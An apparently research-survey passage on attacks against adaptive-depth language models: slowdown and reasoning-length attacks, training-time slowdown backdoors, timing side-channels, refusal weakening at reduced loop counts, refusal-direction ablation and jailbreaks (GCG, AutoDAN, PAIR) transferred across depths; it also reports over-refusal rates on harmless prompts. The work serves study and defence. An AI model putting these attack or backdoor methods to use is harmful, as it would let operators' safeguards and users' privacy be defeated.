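| GLM-5.4, fixed at two passes | 2 passes | 2 passes | 1.0× |

In top-*k* mixture-of-depths, normal and maximum compute use are the same because capacity is fixed. A hostile text can only change which tokens a routed layer processes, perhaps displacing some that are needed for the answer. If tokens are instead routed by a threshold with no separate limit, a text whose tokens all pass would go through every layer, which gives the 1.8 in the table.

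A cap of four loops sets a similar limit. An attack could at most quadruple the looped computation, and only if every token normally stopped after one loop. Ouro's tokens normally run two or three, so the possible increase is smaller. The table shows a larger gap for Huginn because its cap is higher. Huginn's exit rule compares successive predictions, so to exploit that gap an attacker would need text on which the predictions keep changing from loop to loop. DeepSloth, ILFO and WAFFLE all target classifiers that give one answer per input, so their success rates don't carry over directly to a model that generates text, but the limit on added computation still applies because it depends only on the loop counts.

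Equilibrium models are probably vulnerable to slowdowns too, because an input that pushed the layer closer to instability would make the solver run until it reached its step limit. The solver would then stop short of the fixed point, so the attack could make the answer less accurate as well as delay it.

Whether a slowdown matters depends on the system around the network. Doubling the network's running time does no harm if it normally takes 10 milliseconds out of an allowed 100, but breaks the deadline if it normally takes 60. In a self-driving car, detecting a pedestrian one second late may be as bad as not detecting them at all. Gu and colleagues criticise most earlier work for considering only the network's own running time. They list things that can absorb or spread a delay, such as time limits, queues, shared hardware, and how the system handles late answers.

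### Longer answers are the bigger risk

For a model that writes text, the total work is roughly

$$\text{tokens written}\times\text{layer applications per token}$$

Attacks on depth increase the second factor, which the architecture limits to a small multiple of its normal value. The number of tokens is limited only by the maximum length the operator allows. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which one harmless-looking prompt led a model to generate tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Such an attack requires only that the model write a chain of thought, whether or not its architecture is dynamic.

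In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that make other models reason at length. They tested it on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The answers averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for normal prompts. On average, they were 287 times as long as the prompts. A detector that checked both prompts and answers missed 98.4% of the attacks.

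In *RECUR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use questions built on false premises to get models to repeat the same reasoning over and over. Their prompts made outputs up to 11 times as long and reduced the number of tokens a server could process per second by about 90%.

The difference from a depth attack is clearest in a shared system. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, hostile prompts made up 10% of the traffic but used 64.3% of the computing time, even though answers were capped at about 32,000 tokens. If traffic here means requests, each hostile request took about 16 times as long as a normal one. Hostile requests that only doubled the depth would have used 18% of the computing time.

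The effects of the two kinds of attack can also multiply. If a prompt made Ouro write six times as many tokens and run four loops per token instead of 2.5, the total computation would be almost ten times the normal amount, mostly because of the extra tokens.

Gu and colleagues propose a work budget as a common defence. They stress that it must limit the work entering a computationally heavy stage, because a limit on the results leaving that stage comes too late. For example, an object detector that reports at most 100 objects may already have compared thousands of candidates. A maximum loop count and a router's capacity both limit the work going in.

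A cap on answer length also limits computation, since every token takes some, but it is harder to set than a cap on loops. In the *ReasoningBomb* simulation, the cap was far above what normal requests needed, so attackers could still force much longer answers than normal. A much lower cap would cut off answers to honest users' hard questions. A loop cap is easier to set because the difference between four loops and two is small enough that an operator can provision enough computation for the worst case.

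### Planting a slowdown during training

An attacker who controls a network's training can teach it to run longer whenever an input contains a chosen mark, called a trigger, and so doesn't have to calculate a new change for every input. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* with an attack called EfficFrog. They assume the victim has someone else train the network or downloads a trained one from an untrusted source.

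Training a network to slow down on a trigger is difficult because normal data has labels for the right answer but none for the right amount of computation. Chen and colleagues address this with the idea behind DeepSloth. They train every exit to give the correct label on normal images, and the intermediate exits to give a uniform prediction on images with the trigger, which is confined to a small square. The early exits get the most weight because a single confident one would end the computation.

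A VGG-19 network ran an average of 3.4 blocks of layers on triggered CIFAR-10 images when 5% of its training images contained the trigger, and 4.1 blocks when 15% did. Networks with ordinary backdoors, which cause a wrong answer when the trigger appears, ran barely more than one block. This comparison overstates the slowdown, because an ordinary backdoor makes the network confident in its wrong answer, so it stops at about the first exit. In a related test, networks with no backdoor used 1.2 to 1.8 blocks per image, which suggests that the trigger roughly doubles or triples the computation.

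Poisoning a smaller share of the data adds much less computation. With only 100 triggered images in the training set, the increase was 17% to 31%. A trigger also can't make the network run past its maximum depth, so the bound for hostile inputs holds for planted triggers too.

The greater danger is that the backdoor is hard to find. On normal images, the altered networks had nearly the same accuracy and running time as clean ones, so a buyer who checked both would see nothing wrong. Two existing detection methods failed too, because they look for triggers that change the answer. Early exits can also hide ordinary backdoors, which change the answer. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) describes one that poisons only the shallow layers and stays concealed when the attacker releases the model.

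### What exit depth reveals about the training data

The depth at which a network stops can also reveal private information. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a network's training data. If a hospital trained the network on its patients' records, a correct guess shows that someone was a patient there. The attack works because networks tend to respond differently to memorised examples than to new ones, for instance with higher confidence.

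Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, first found that early exits can make it harder to tell which images a network was trained on. They trained a 56-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without intermediate exits, then tried to tell its training images from an equal number of others, so guessing would be right half the time. An attack using the network's output probabilities was right 71% of the time on the ordinary network, but only 54% on the one with exits. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to reduced overfitting, meaning that the network with exits memorised less of its training data.

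However, deeper exits leaked more, probably because they use more of the network, which can memorise more. An attacker who also knows where an image exited can therefore better interpret the network's probabilities for it. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, this knowledge raised the attack's success from 68% to 77%.

The attacker can work out the exit from response times, without the operator revealing it. Li and colleagues sent many images to a network, measured the response times and sorted them into clusters. The number of clusters gave the number of exits, and the order of the clusters gave their depths. This method identified the exit almost 100% of the time. Knowing the exit still helped the attacker when the practice network had a different design from the target or was trained on data from a different source.

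Their defence, TimeGuard, holds back predictions that are ready. Li and colleagues report that it removes the advantage gained from timing while keeping most of the efficiency. If every answer were delayed to match the slowest, timing would reveal nothing about the exit, but users would get no faster answers, though the operator would still save computation.

### Reading a conversation from its timing

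In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends the inputs. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) instead considers an attacker who only watches another person's encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or anyone on the same wireless network. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not when each piece arrives.

They mainly studied speculative decoding and related methods, which draft several tokens and check them together, as LayerSkip does. When the text is predictable, the model accepts most drafts and several tokens arrive at once. When it isn't, the model rejects them and tokens arrive more slowly. The pattern of delays therefore depends on the content.

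The attacker sends the service many prompts of known kinds, trains a classifier on the delays, and then applies the classifier to the victim's traffic. On open-source systems, after watching ten messages, Carlini and Nasr could tell a conversation about medical symptoms from one about programming 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

Commercial services leaked too:

| Service | What the attacker had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing |
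|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 | Medical or programming question | 79% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4o | Medical or programming question | 82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 | One of ten languages | 49% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | One of two known prompts | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | One of two known prompts | 100% | 50% |

Carlini and Nasr's attack on Claude at first succeeded only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. They used the size of each packet to work out how many tokens it held, and correcting for this raised the rate to 100%. The attack only had to tell apart two prompts known in advance, which is much easier than learning what a stranger is writing about, so the ChatGPT results are the better guide to the practical risk.

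The leak grew as the services got more efficient, and the attack worked better on each new version. The GPT-4 model of June 2023 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, while the GPT-4 Turbo release of April 2024 answered easy questions twice as fast as hard ones. But after about a month, the classifier trained for GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing, though the one for Claude still worked. OpenAI had presumably changed how it ran GPT-3.5.

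A stronger attacker can add text to the victim's prompt and have the model answer it repeatedly, without seeing the prompt or the answers. A company whose app passes its users' private text to another company's model could be in this position. Carlini and Nasr recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers from open-source systems by combining the timings of many such requests.

They also list mixture-of-depths as vulnerable, after studying the algorithm but without running an attack on it. This looks right for text generation, where each new token enters or skips a routed layer, and skipping can save a little time. It is less convincing for prompt processing with top-*k* selection, because the layer handles the same number of tokens whatever the prompt contains.

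A looped model with an exit rule could leak in the same way, since a token that runs four loops takes longer than one that runs two. Capping the loops limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Four possible loop counts can reveal at most

$$\log_2 4 = 2\ \text{bits per token}$$

or 200 bits over a 100-token answer, though the real figure should be much lower because the counts follow patterns and network delays add noise. In a batch that waits for its deepest token, the timing also depends on what other users are writing. A model that runs the same number of loops on every token reveals nothing through its loop count.

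Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic that April, and they report defences that prevent it completely. A server could, for example, release tokens at a constant rate. As with TimeGuard, someone has to choose that rate. A rate slow enough to hide every difference delays the easy tokens, but at a faster rate the hard tokens arrive late and leave visible gaps.

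## Whether models still refuse harmful requests when they compute less

Azizi and colleagues tested whether ordinary quality checks are enough when an operator lowers the loop count to save money. They ran four released Ouro models and Huginn at different loop counts and compared the models' problem-solving performance with how reliably they refused harmful requests.

### Measuring refusals in text that is getting worse

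The researchers used 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones from three public test sets. Half of the harmless prompts cover the same topics as 100 of the harmful ones, so a model can't tell those apart by subject alone. The other half come from XSTest, which is used to identify models that refuse too readily. Each model chose its most probable token at every step and could write up to 512 tokens.

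Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, an open model that rates safety, classified each answer as harmful or not and as a refusal or not. A search for openings such as "I cannot" supplemented its labels.

A judge like this can count nonsense as a harmful answer. Asked how to get past plagiarism detection, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with one loop wrote about "the use of bypassing bypasses" and then repeated ".com" more than 180 times. The judge counted this as harmful compliance because the answer stayed on topic and never refused. To remove such answers, Azizi and colleagues drop any in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or more than 2% of the neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice.

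They also measured refusals in four ways, because fewer loops can change the length of an answer as well as its content:

- Plain generation scores whatever the model writes.
- The forced-answer test cuts the model's reasoning short and scores only the answer that follows, since some models use up all their tokens on reasoning.
- The equal-length test cuts each answer to the shortest one that the same prompt produced at any loop count.
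- The last test generates no text. It compares the probability the model gives to a sentence that starts to comply with the probability it gives to a fixed refusal.

### Fewer loops, more harmful answers

The table shows results from plain generation, after the text filter, for three of the Ouro models. The "Thinking" versions had extra training in reasoning. The mathematics scores are for 120 problems from GSM8K.

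| Model | Loops | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 71.6% | 15.1% | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |
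| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 51.7% |
| | 2 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 80.0% |

With two of its four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its mathematics accuracy, but harmful compliance rose from 3.8% (10 of 260 answers) to 20.5% (53 of 258). That rise is far too large to be chance. The accuracy figure is less certain, because the model solved only 10 fewer problems out of 120. With three loops, harmful compliance was 5.4% and the model solved 79.2% of the mathematics problems, so removing one loop did little damage.

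Halving the number of loops affected the larger Thinking model much less. Its harmful answers rose from 9 to 14, which could easily be chance. With a single loop they rose to 86 out of 250, and 96% of its answers to harmful prompts still passed the text filter. An operator would probably have to choose a single loop deliberately, because the smaller Thinking model still ran an average of 2.4 loops when its exit gate used the threshold that stopped it earliest of those tested.

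The 62.2% for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with one loop overstates how often the model gave readable harmful answers, because it covers only the 98 answers that passed the filter, 61 of which were harmful. The model gave such answers to 23% of all 260 prompts, only slightly more than the 20% with two loops.

Some of the answers counted as harmful would be of little use to anyone. For example, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with one loop responded to a request about insider trading with three generic steps surrounded by warnings, while with four loops it refused.

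The exact rates depend on the judge and on how the model picks its tokens. With a larger version of the same judge, the one-loop rate for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fell from 34.4% to 20.4%, and the full-depth rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9%. Azizi and colleagues did not try a judge from a different model family.

When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking chose its tokens partly at random, as chatbots usually do, its refusal gap with one loop fell from 0.133 to 0.029. Azizi and colleagues therefore call their main figures conservative. That is right for the refusal gap but not for harmful compliance, which also fell, from 62.2% to 33.2%. With two loops, choosing tokens partly at random changed almost nothing on either measure.

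The three tests that generate text gave nearly the same refusal gaps at two or more loops, and in all three the gap fell sharply at one loop. The test without generation gave the same pattern for the smaller models. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and on 77.0% at one loop. On harmless prompts the share rose only from 76% to 78%, so the change is specific to harmful requests.

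This test found no effect for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, although the model's written answers clearly got worse. The test is also a poor measure of how safe a model is in absolute terms. Ouro-1.4B preferred the complying sentence on 89.5% of harmful prompts at full depth, but refused 88.7% of them when it wrote its own answers.

### Does refusal fall faster than ability?

Azizi and colleagues argue that refusal is the first ability to go as loops are removed. To compare it with mathematics, they divide each one-loop score by the same model's full-depth score. With *D* for the refusal gap and *A* for accuracy, the result for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking is

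$$\frac{D_1}{D_4}-\frac{A_1}{A_4}=\frac{0.133}{0.827}-\frac{0.308}{0.775}\approx 0.16-0.40=-0.24$$

A negative difference means the model lost more of its refusal gap than of its accuracy. The 95% interval runs from −0.43 to −0.05, so the difference is statistically significant. For the other two models the differences are −0.19 and −0.09, and both intervals include zero, so the claim has clear support in only one of the three models.

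How the loss of refusal compares with the loss of ability also depends on the task, because school mathematics is easy for these models. Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, tested the Thinking models on much harder problems at each loop count. With two loops, the 1.4B model scored 25.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 46.3% at full depth, so it kept 54% of its ability on these problems but 78% of its refusal gap. With one loop, it solved almost none of the AIME problems and kept 16% of its refusal gap. The danger is that an operator using fewer loops checks only easy tasks and misses the damage that a test on hard mathematics would reveal immediately.

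Huginn shows a similar pattern. The released model refuses too unreliably for such a test, complying with 45.5% of harmful requests even at full depth. Azizi and colleagues therefore trained it to refuse, using 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, along with ordinary instructions and mathematics. During training, they scored only the output of the last loop. The trained model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at 32 loops and 19.4% at four.

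With eight loops, a quarter of full depth, the rate was only 4.0%. At that depth, the released Huginn has already lost more than half of its mathematics score. The comparison is rough because Azizi and colleagues did not measure the mathematics score of the version they trained. But it suggests that Huginn's mathematics degrades before its refusals do, the reverse of what they found in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The Huginn result therefore confirms that running too few loops weakens refusals, but does not show that refusals weaken before other abilities.

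One of the model's harmful answers also did not fulfil the request. When told to write an article blaming 5G for COVID-19, the model with four loops wrote one sentence claiming that 5G prevents the disease from spreading.

### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, had already found that more loops made the models safer. They tested the models on the 330 harmful prompts in HEx-PHI and had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score fell as they raised the loop count from one to eight, although they had trained the models with four. General knowledge, by contrast, peaked at four loops and then declined. At four loops, the two Thinking models gave answers with the worst score to three prompts (0.9%) and one prompt (0.3%).

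Wang and colleagues also found that plain harmful requests succeed less often at greater depth, though jailbreaks can reverse the pattern.

The two research groups explain the improvement differently. Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro's internal states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", along the directions in which the states varied most. The states for the two sets of questions moved further apart with each loop, and most unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between the sets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a shallow model gives unsafe answers because it has trouble telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

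Azizi and colleagues think the shallow model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but fails to act on the difference. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to separate the two. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

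These findings are compatible because a plot of the largest variations can miss a difference that a trained probe detects. Harmfulness may therefore be present in the state from the start and only become prominent later. A high probe score also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because the probe could be relying on differences in wording.

Azizi and colleagues studied what the later loops add by looking for a direction in the model's internal state associated with refusal. They calculated it by subtracting the average state for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. They then used cosine similarity to compare the direction after each loop with the direction at full depth.

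| Model | Similarity after one loop | Similarity after two loops | Share of refusal gap kept at one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.49 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.84 | 0.97 | 56% |

A similarity of 0.41 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. Azizi and colleagues conclude that harmfulness can be detected early, but that the direction that turns it into a refusal has not yet settled. They note in support that the larger model's direction settles soonest and that model keeps the most refusals. This pattern does not hold for the two smaller models. Of the two, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has the more settled direction but loses more of its refusals.

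Experiments that changed the state directly give stronger evidence. When Azizi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B at full depth, its refusal rate fell from 95% to 13% on harmful prompts and from 15% to 5% on harmless ones. The same change had a smaller effect on the Thinking models, whose refusal rates fell from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%, so those models must have other ways of producing a refusal.

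Adding the full-depth direction to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop raised its refusal rate from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed the gap between these rates much less. In the other two models, adding the full-depth direction raised both rates by similar amounts, so they refused more often without getting better at choosing what to refuse.

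Results on Ouro-1.4B show that refusal can depend on this one direction, and results on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking show that supplying it can restore selective refusal at one loop, but no model clearly shows both.

The explanation fits one of the published answers. In the insider-trading example, the one-loop model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and warned against giving instructions, but then gave an outline in its answer. Olszowiec and colleagues found that one loop is usually enough to settle which token an Ouro model writes, which helps explain why the text is fluent after so few loops. A refusal may depend on a few of the tokens that one loop doesn't settle, especially at the start of an answer.

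### Skipping layers in an ordinary model

Layer skipping can also weaken refusals. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared the chat version of Llama 3 8B with versions modified by FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, the two methods by Luo and colleagues that add routers and adapters without changing the model's weights. Li and Harris used a separate model, WildGuard, to judge the answers.

| Test | Full Llama | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
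|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests: unsafe answers | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% |
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests: unsafe answers | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% |
| StrongREJECT, plain harmful requests: unsafe answers | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% |
| XSTest, harmless requests: refusals | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% |
| School mathematics: accuracy | 70.36% | 65.66% | 63.28% |

The WildJailbreak percentages fit a sample of 96 prompts, which would mean 8, 40 and 30 unsafe answers. FlexiDepth's result is more convincing than DiffSkip's, because 92% of DiffSkip's WildJailbreak answers degenerated into repetition. Unlike Azizi and colleagues, Li and Harris did not drop such answers before scoring.

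The damage came mainly from skipping while the model read the prompt. When Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run every layer for the prompt, and skip only while writing, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell to 9.6%. Running every layer only while writing left them at 36.4%. With every layer running in both phases, the rate was 7.6%, close to the full model's. (The three restored figures fit 250 prompts rather than 96, so the comparison with 41.67% may mix samples.)

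However, when the model ran every layer only while processing the prompt, it also refused 27.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 12.0% for ordinary FlexiDepth and 7.2% when every layer ran for the response too.

If the same holds for looped models, it matters for systems like LoopDuet, which uses fewer loops for reading than for writing. If a server lowers the reading depth at busy times, the model might refuse harmful requests less often, but none of these studies tested that.

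More computation didn't always make the model safer. Running every layer only while the model wrote its answer slightly raised the share of unsafe answers on both plain test sets, from 11.9% to 13.2% on HarmBench and from 1.6% to 2.2% on StrongREJECT. Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time. Restoring layer 18 or 20 while the model read the prompt reduced unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 32 changed nothing, and restoring some others made the model less safe. These rates are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, in which one answer changes the rate by about three percentage points. The large effects of layers 18 and 20 are probably real, but small differences between the other layers mean little.

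Like Azizi and colleagues, Li and Harris found that a model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt even when its activations show that the prompt is harmful. A probe at layer 16 detected harmful prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still led to a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had classified them as dangerous. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report but wrote it when layer 21 was skipped. Such reversals were rare, with the skipping of a single later layer turning a refusal into compliance in six cases and leaving 170 refusals unchanged.

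### Why two tests on ordinary models disagree

Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from two ordinary models, to check whether their result was specific to looping. In both, mathematics accuracy fell more than refusal did. With 26 of its 28 layers, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62% of its mathematics accuracy and 89% of its refusal gap. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 51% and 81%. Both differences are statistically significant, and Azizi and colleagues take them as evidence that looped models lose refusals in a different way. However, Llama 3 8B, also an ordinary model, kept 93% of its mathematics accuracy with FlexiDepth while giving five times as many unsafe answers on WildJailbreak.

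Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the layers are removed. Removing them without further training quickly ruins the model's text. With two layers removed, only 35% of Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts passed the text filter. With 21 removed, it wrote strings of nonsense, which the judge labelled as refusals for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model in that state has low harmful compliance because it can't give a useful answer to any prompt.

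FlexiDepth's trained routers and adapters keep the model fluent enough to give harmful answers. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that FlexiDepth still ran 89% of Llama's layers on 1,000 everyday requests and took 2% longer per token than the full model. An operator could therefore make the model much less safe without saving any time.

The adapters may be part of the problem, because their training rewarded good text and low computation but not refusals. Safety returned to normal when Li and Harris made every layer run, but this also took the adapters out of use, so the result doesn't show whether skipping layers or using the adapters had made the model less safe.

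The prompts also differ. Azizi and colleagues used plain harmful requests, while Li and Harris found their largest increases on disguised ones. On StrongREJECT, FlexiDepth's increase is about four extra unsafe answers in more than 300. But on HarmBench, plain requests succeeded three times as often as with the full model, so the choice of prompts explains only part of the difference.

How often a model refuses at full depth also affects the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 44.5% of harmless prompts with all its layers in place, so its refusal rate would have to fall a long way before it started helping with harmful ones. Llama gave few unsafe answers to WildJailbreak at full depth, but it also refused 22% of that set's harmless prompts. FlexiDepth refused only 5% of them, so some of its extra compliance reflects less caution with disguised requests in general, whether harmful or not.

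Judges can also score broken text as either unsafe or a refusal. Li and Harris tested a version of Llama with a quarter of its layers pruned, which solved 2% of the mathematics problems and nearly always got stuck repeating itself. WildGuard counted 73% of its StrongREJECT answers as unsafe. It also counted 77% of the answers to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, just as the judge in the Qwen3 test had treated nonsense as refusal. Neither figure is strong evidence of what a user would get from such a model.

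Other results suggest that ordinary models can refuse fewer harmful requests while staying coherent. Li and Harris also tested Qwen2.5-7B with Router-Tuning, which adds routers but no adapters. When the routers could skip whole layers, the share of unsafe answers to plain HarmBench requests rose from 4.4% to 81.1%, although mathematics accuracy was unchanged and the text seldom repeated itself. This would be the strongest such result, but the same model also gained more than five points on HellaSwag, which skipping layers is unlikely to cause. The two versions may therefore differ in more than their routers.

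*Who's asking?* (2024) had found something similar when ordinary chat models answered from earlier layers. Human raters judged more of the answers harmful, and more of them uninformative, than when the models used all their layers.

The removal test is therefore too crude to show that looped models are special. Both sets of results fit a simpler interpretation, that cutting computation weakens refusals when the model can still write a useful answer. Looped models stay fluent with fewer passes partly because their training prepares them for it, while FlexiDepth stays fluent because of its routers and adapters.

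### Small models and incidental refusals

The looped models in these tests have only 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters. Researchers have had little choice, as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* describes Ouro as the only open family its authors knew of that combines an adjustable loop count with reasoning ability. Greater size seems to help when the loop count is cut moderately but not when it is cut severely. In the equal-length test with two loops, harmful compliance was 9.0% for the larger base Ouro and 23.2% for the smaller one. With one loop, the rates were 36.1% and 35.2%.

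Ouro's refusals may also be less robust than those of a commercial model. Zhu and colleagues trained the Thinking versions on about 8.3 million examples of mathematics, code, science and chat, and list no set devoted to refusals, so the refusals may be a by-product of other training. The Huginn experiment shows that explicit refusal training at full depth doesn't remove the problem, but that training used only 1,200 refusals, and the serious damage in Huginn appeared at an eighth of full depth.

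GLM-5.4 is far larger than any model in these tests. Its loop count is fixed, so an operator currently can't lower it. That could change if Z.ai goes ahead with giving harder tasks more loops.

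## Attacks that succeed at one depth and not another

Most of these tests used plain requests not adapted to a particular depth. An attacker can instead search for an input that fools a network at some depths but not others. Researchers showed this with early-exit image classifiers before anyone tried it on looped language models.

### Right at the last layer, wrong at every earlier exit

Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, looked for small changes to an image that fool all the early exits but leave the final layer's answer alone. With *f<sub>i</sub>* for the label at exit *i* and *N* for the final exit, an altered image *x′* counts as a success if

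$$f_N(x')=f_N(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_i(x')\ne f_N(x)\ \text{ for every } i<N$$

A developer who runs such an image through the full network sees the usual label and no sign of an attack. A detector that checks only the final output misses it too. In normal use, though, many inputs leave the network at an early exit, and all the early exits give this image the wrong label.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded, for an attacker who knows the network's weights. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

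| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35% | 86% |
| MobileNet | 11% | 97% |
| ResNet-56 | 81% | 96% |

Two standard attacks, which made no attempt to protect the final label, met both conditions at most 2% of the time.

The 11% for MobileNet understates the problem. Its last two exits are only two layers apart and tend to give the same prediction, so the failed attempts usually fooled every exit except those two. However, a successful attack doesn't guarantee a wrong answer in use, because the definition of success ignores confidence. If no early exit is confident enough, the image reaches the final layer and gets the right label, but more slowly.

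The attack was much less effective on a network other than the one it was built for. On CIFAR-10, the final label stayed the same in 73% to 89% of such cases, but the images fooled only 0.7 to 2.3 early exits on average.

Attacks can also succeed at the final layer and fail earlier. When Haque and Yang attacked an ordinary network's final layer using its weights, more than 77% of the images also fooled the first exit. When they built the images on a different network, more than 45% of the CIFAR-10 images failed to fool VGG-16's first exit, which comes after only two layers.

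### Jailbreaks built at one loop count and used at another

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks built at one depth also work at others in the two base Ouro models. They used three published methods: GCG, which searches for an odd-looking string of tokens; AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts; and PAIR, which has a second language model revise the prompt in response to the target's answers. For each method, they built prompts against the model running one, two, three and four loops, then ran every prompt at all four loop counts. With requests from four public test sets, this made 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 conditions per model. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

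| Model and method | Attack success, same loop count | Attack success, different loop count | At least one of four prompts worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, GCG | 74.1% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B, AutoDAN | 49.6% | 43.8% | 74.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B, PAIR | 61.2% | 41.7% | 74.9% |
| Ouro-2.6B, GCG | 81.8% | 74.0% | 94.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B, AutoDAN | 51.6% | 51.5% | 81.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, PAIR | 85.7% | 64.1% | 97.7% |

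Without a jailbreak, the same requests succeeded about 29% of the time on the smaller model and 30% on the larger one.

An attack works better when its prompt was built for the depth at which the model runs, but it keeps most of its strength at other depths. PAIR on the smaller model lost the most, about a third, while AutoDAN on the larger model lost almost nothing. An operator therefore couldn't rely on unpredictable changes to the loop count as a defence.

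In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of the four prompts, one built for each depth, got a harmful answer. Some of the increase comes from having four attempts, so it doesn't measure how much the variety of depths helps an attacker.

The effect of depth can be erratic. In one of their examples, Ouro-2.6B received a jailbreak after safety training that asked how to steal medical records. The classifier labelled the attack a failure at one and three loops and a success at two and four. But at two loops, the model gave a general overview and declined to give specific instructions, and at four it outlined an answer, judged the outline unsafe and refused. Attack success rates can therefore include answers of little use to an attacker.

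### When more loops make a model less safe

Wang and colleagues also averaged the results at each loop count. The jailbreak columns cover all three methods and all four source depths.

| Loops | Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 41.1% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 48.9% | 21.7% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 61.8% | 29.6% | 72.9% |
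| 4 | 24.4% | 61.1% | 28.3% | 71.5% |

Jailbreaks succeeded more often at full depth than at one loop, about twice as often on the smaller model and about one and a half times as often on the larger one. Almost all of the larger model's increase came with the second loop.

On plain requests, safety did not improve consistently with depth. The larger model was safer with four loops than with one, but safest with two. The smaller model was about as safe with one loop as with four, and least safe with two. Azizi and colleagues found a much clearer improvement with depth on plain requests, but they used a partly different set of prompts and a different judge, and they excluded broken answers.

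More loops could help a jailbreak because the attack has to do two things. It must prevent a refusal, and the model must then be able to write a harmful answer:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{no refusal})\times\Pr(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{no refusal})$$

Extra loops tend to make the model less likely to comply with a harmful request, but more likely to write a usable answer if it does. When the request is plain, the outcome usually depends on whether the model refuses. A strong jailbreak may suppress refusals at every depth, so the outcome would depend mainly on how well the model writes, which improves with more loops. With one loop, Ouro-1.4B wrote such repetitive text that Azizi and colleagues dropped 41% of its answers to harmful prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues scored every answer. This explanation would also fit Najmuldeen and Mousavi's finding that early exits were harder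 to jailbreak than the full model, but nobody has tested it directly.

The averages may also make one loop look safer than it is. Three-quarters of the jailbreaks tested at one loop targeted a deeper setting, and some of those may work less well there. An attacker who knew the model ran one loop would build prompts for that depth.

### Ready-made templates at low loop counts

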